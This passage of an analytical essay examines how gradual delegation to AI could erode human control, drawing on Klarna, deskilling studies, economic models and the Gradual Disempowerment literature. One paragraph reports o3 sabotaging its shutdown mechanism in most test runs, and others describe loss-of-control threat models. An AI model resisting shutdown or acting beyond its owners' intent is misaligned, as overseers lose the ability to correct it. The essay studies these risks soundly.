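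Public distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI. EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 84% had used AI in the previous six months and 16% had used systems that act without human intervention. EY concluded that adoption was outpacing confidence.

Customers have more influence when they can leave. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

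Such a reversal makes financial sense when losing customers costs a company more than the software saves. Suppose software saves €4 per conversation, and each customer is worth €200. If talking to the software instead of a person makes an extra 3% of customers leave, the company loses €6 per conversation and should bring people back. If better software cuts that to 1%, the loss is €2 and the company should automate again. Pressure from customers therefore weakens as the software improves. It did not protect the people caught up in Robodebt at all, because they had no other welfare agency to go to.

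A company can also keep the human option but make it hard to use. If customers have to wait forty minutes to speak to a person, most will settle for the software.

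## From many delegated decisions to loss of human control

A bank that dislikes its lending software can usually hire loan officers again. The worry about losing control concerns a world in which thousands of institutions have delegated, each for sensible reasons, and few can go back. The argument combines three claims:

1. Incentives favour handing most of the decisions that matter to AI systems.
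2. These delegations add up and become hard to reverse.
3. The systems' choices diverge from what people want.

If all three claims are true, people lose control without any AI seizing power. Any one of them could also be false on its own. Institutions might delegate nearly everything but keep enough skilled staff to take decisions back, or they might depend on AI permanently and be happy with what it does.

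*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) emphasizes dependence most. In its account, AI systems first write e-mails and do office work, and later run whole departments and supply chains. Business speeds up, so companies need still more AI to keep pace. Eventually, switching off the systems would do enormous damage to a country, as switching off its power grid would. Armed forces can't give up their systems either, because they would lose to enemies that kept theirs. The paper describes this mechanism but doesn't measure how far the process has advanced.

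AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the premise that AI systems become better, cheaper or faster decision-makers than people. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters, and the systems can also use their skill to take decisions that nobody gave them. The conclusion is that people lose control of the future and it goes badly by human standards. The claim that it goes badly needs its own defence, because people could in principle do well without controlling the future, as children with good parents do.

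### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

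In the United States, payment for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Most of a café's customers have money for coffee because somebody pays them to work. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, the money would go to whoever controlled the systems, and businesses would produce more of what those buyers wanted.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who ruins the population loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, so the outcome depends heavily on the institutions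 a country already has.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could spread only through human minds. An idea that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep spreading an idea even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data for later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

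People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose they do 95% of all spending today, and companies run by AI systems do the rest. If people's spending grows by 2% a year and the AI-run companies' by 10%, in 50 years people will spend 2.7 times as much as now, but their share of the total will have fallen to 30%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse scenario, absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

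The GDP figures show that the American economy has relied heavily on people so far, but the claim about how institutions would behave without that reliance is an inference from partial cases such as oil states.

### How much would institutions hand over?

There is good evidence that incentives favour delegation, but most of it concerns routine decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI delegate far more than most companies, but people there still decide whether to release a model. The prediction that AI will make most of the important decisions goes well beyond this evidence.

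Kulveit and colleagues add two incentives that could push delegation further. The first comes from tax and employment law. If an employee earns €40,000 and the employer pays another €10,000 in social contributions, replacing the employee with an AI system that costs €45,000 saves the employer €5,000, while the government loses €10,000 in contributions. The second applies to rulers. As long as a ruler could control them, AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders for reasons of conscience.

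Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. Their essay announces a new research organisation and states a position without testing it. The slow spread of profits from AI and the long delay before factories gained much from electricity are consistent with their view.

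If institutions handed over 10% of their remaining human decisions each year, people would be making fewer than half of today's decisions within seven years. At 2% a year, reaching that point would take about 34 years. The slower pace would give parliaments time to pass many laws and researchers time to learn which kinds of delegation go wrong.

Slow delegation can still end in dependence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity among "normal" technologies. Electricity spread over decades, and hardly any country could now do without it. People still control power stations, though, so people can depend on a technology without losing control of it.

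### Skills that fade

Dependence on AI can begin when individuals lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. The doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

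The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

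This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build, so the doctors might have kept the skill but paid less attention on days the AI was off. The study doesn't show whether their performance would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

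Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to act on their own values. Likewise, a hospital whose AI worked every day might find more cancers overall, even if its doctors became worse at finding them without it. Fading skills become dangerous when the AI fails, or when the hospital relies on the same doctors to notice the AI's mistakes. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 needed to fly by hand for only a few minutes, but the survival of everyone on board depended on their doing it well.

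### Experts nobody trains

An institution could replace a doctor whose skills had faded, as long as someone was training new doctors. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI threatens this supply as well, because beginners learn by doing the routine work that companies automate first. They call the problem the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, a society's stock of expertise changes each year by

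δ × (study)^γ × (practice + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × (existing expertise)

Here δ is how quickly people learn, γ is how much study matters compared with practice, σ is how realistic the simulations are, and d is the share of expertise that disappears each year. Study and practice are multiplied together, so extra lectures can only partly replace missing practice.

If γ is 0.3 and AI takes over nine-tenths of the practice, new expertise forms at a fifth of the old rate. If retirement and forgetting remove 5% of the stock of expertise each year, it falls to about two-thirds of its original level after ten years, half after twenty, and eventually a fifth. A company that automated its junior work would notice little at first, because its senior staff would still be there.

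Each company also has too little reason to train people who may leave for its rivals. Suppose training a junior costs a bank €50,000 more than using software, and produces an expert worth €80,000 more than their salary to whichever bank employs them. Training is worthwhile for the banks as a group. But if half the trainees leave for rivals, the bank that paid for the training gets back only €40,000 per trainee on average, so it uses software instead.

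Students may respond to automation before it happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which would leave companies with fewer people to hire and a stronger reason to automate. Experts also speed up automation, because their corrections of an AI's mistakes become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. An expert who refuses to help gains little, since a company can pay another expert to provide similar data.

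The evidence for this is thin. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their model but doesn't show that expertise has declined. They also think AI could train people faster than ordinary work does, by creating realistic practice cases. In the example above, if trainees replaced the lost hours with simulations half as useful as real work, expertise would settle at about two-thirds of its original level instead of a fifth. But somebody would have to pay for the simulated hours, whereas junior employees used to learn while doing work that customers paid for.

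### The cost of going back alone

An institution that regrets delegating decisions may still find the change too expensive to reverse. Suppose a bank discovers hidden errors in its software that cost €3 million a year. Loan officers would avoid these errors but cost €2 million a year more than the software. If the bank still employed its loan officers, it would switch back and gain €1 million a year.

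If the bank first had to spend €8 million on recruitment and training, it would need eight years to recover the money. It might never recover it if rivals that kept the software could undercut its prices and take customers worth another €1.5 million a year. The bank would then keep the software even though it regretted buying it. If all the banks switched back together, none would lose customers to the others, but someone would have to organise this.

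Klarna's return to human customer service shows that companies can sometimes give work back to people after handing it to AI. But Klarna needed people with fairly common skills, and it kept its AI assistant. A company that needed to hire specialists with ten years' training would find the change much harder to reverse, especially if its whole industry had stopped training them.

Whether delegation becomes hard to reverse depends on the job. There is some evidence that skills fade and plenty of evidence that companies respond to their rivals, but no one has yet documented an entire industry that wanted to take its decisions back from AI and couldn't.

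### When every system does what its owner wants

Even irreversible delegation would do little harm if AI systems made the choices people wanted, but Catalini and colleagues expect the systems to drift away from human intentions as they take on work that people lack the resources to check. In their model, safety work and training on human data improve alignment, while the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify reduces it.

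Suppose alignment runs from 0 to 100, safety work and human data add 3 points a year, and each percentage point of the gap subtracts 0.1 points a year. Alignment holds steady when the gap is 30 points and declines when it is wider. But nobody has measured these quantities, and the drift the equation predicts is one of its assumptions.

Some experiments do show AI systems acting against instructions. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model, while solving mathematics problems, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. In follow-up tests with stricter instructions, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever resisted. Developers have replaced all these models, and the results varied so much that they are weak evidence about AI systems in general.

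Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could gradually lose control even if AI systems never misunderstand their instructions, revolt or conspire. Suppose an insurer tells its AI system to raise profits within the law. The system finds that a longer appeals form discourages claims, and that lobbying will keep the form legal. It has done exactly what the insurer wanted, but customers are worse off. People already do such things, and Kulveit and colleagues give the tobacco industry as an example. It spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. They expect AI to act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

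Even individual users don't always prefer the AI that serves them best. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for those that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In other conversations, some users repeatedly asked for messages to a romantic partner and seemed to send them word for word. A few, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted it.

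Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse while its customers reported being happier. The share of rated conversations with such risks also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the people giving feedback may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it covered private chats, so it is only indirect evidence about banks or governments. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

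The opposite view is that delegating to well-aligned systems is harmless or even good. The main argument for this view, which AI Impacts raises against its own case, is that people already use software that far outperforms them at many tasks and don't generally seem to become disempowered. A navigation app makes hundreds of small choices on a journey, but the driver still decides where to go. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial also did better after handing one decision to software.

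This reply is strong where people can tell whether they are getting what they asked for, but weaker where they can't. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old heir to a trillion-dollar company choosing an adult to run it. Some applicants may be honest and capable, in which case delegating is the child's best option. But the child can't tell them apart from those who merely interview well.

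As Mowshowitz reports, the economist Tyler Cowen assumes that people will own the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act independently because the systems then get better results. Both could be right, since owners could keep formal authority without having much real authority. For example, a shareholder who can sell a company at any time may still have no idea how its AI managers make decisions.

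In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using law to strengthen the link between AI systems and their owners. AI systems would run "algorithmic corporations", each with identifiable human owners and a digital certificate required for every contract or payment. A court could then trace a harmful action to a particular corporation and its owners. This would make it easier to hold someone liable but wouldn't ensure that the owners understood what their corporation was doing.

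### Could society still change course?

Governments could tax or restrict AI systems even if individual companies couldn't afford to give them up. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such checks would be enough, because economic power can also weaken the government that is supposed to restrain it. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income may also create a new problem. People could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work.

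Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse, when people also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also argues that expectations alone could provoke a sudden upheaval, or "social singularity", before very advanced AI arrives.

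The two sides disagree about whether each loss of influence leads to more losses or provokes resistance. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. If every loss causes another half as large, in politics or culture for example, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points. If each loss caused another at least as large, people would eventually lose all their influence. But if every loss provokes a reaction that reverses half of the previous change, the total is 10 − 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 7 points. Neither side has measured which case is closest to the truth.

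History supports part of Jedlička's case. People have often resisted new technology, and countries have regulated it differently, so a "global and permanent" loss of control is unlikely to arrive everywhere in the same way. But Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that society might drift for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before unrest broke out, and that the unrest might fail.

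Workers' bargaining power may rise before it falls. While a company still needs people for the last 10% of its work, a strike can stop all of it. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. Workers might therefore feel the least need to organise when they have the most power to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but call such limits mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and argues that stopping people from using powerful AI would be harder than stopping companies from developing it. Governments do restrict profitable products, though. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until a regulator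 approves it, even though delays cost them money.

Even widespread dependence on AI would not prove that people had permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that they might still have the right to decide, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain why all of these would fail, and evidence that companies are delegating more doesn't show why.

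Small disagreements about each step can produce large disagreements about the outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will make most of the decisions that matter. They then give a 50% chance to each of three further steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened: the change is hard to reverse, the systems' choices seriously diverge from what people want, and nobody can repair the damage. Together, these estimates imply a 10% chance of permanently losing control. Someone who put each figure 10 percentage points higher would arrive at 19%. These numbers are illustrative, and there is much less evidence for the last three steps than for the first.

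To get better evidence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. An institution could test its own dependence more directly by switching its AI off for a week each year and recording which decisions its staff could still make, how long they took and how many were wrong. These drills would also build resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues consider the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.
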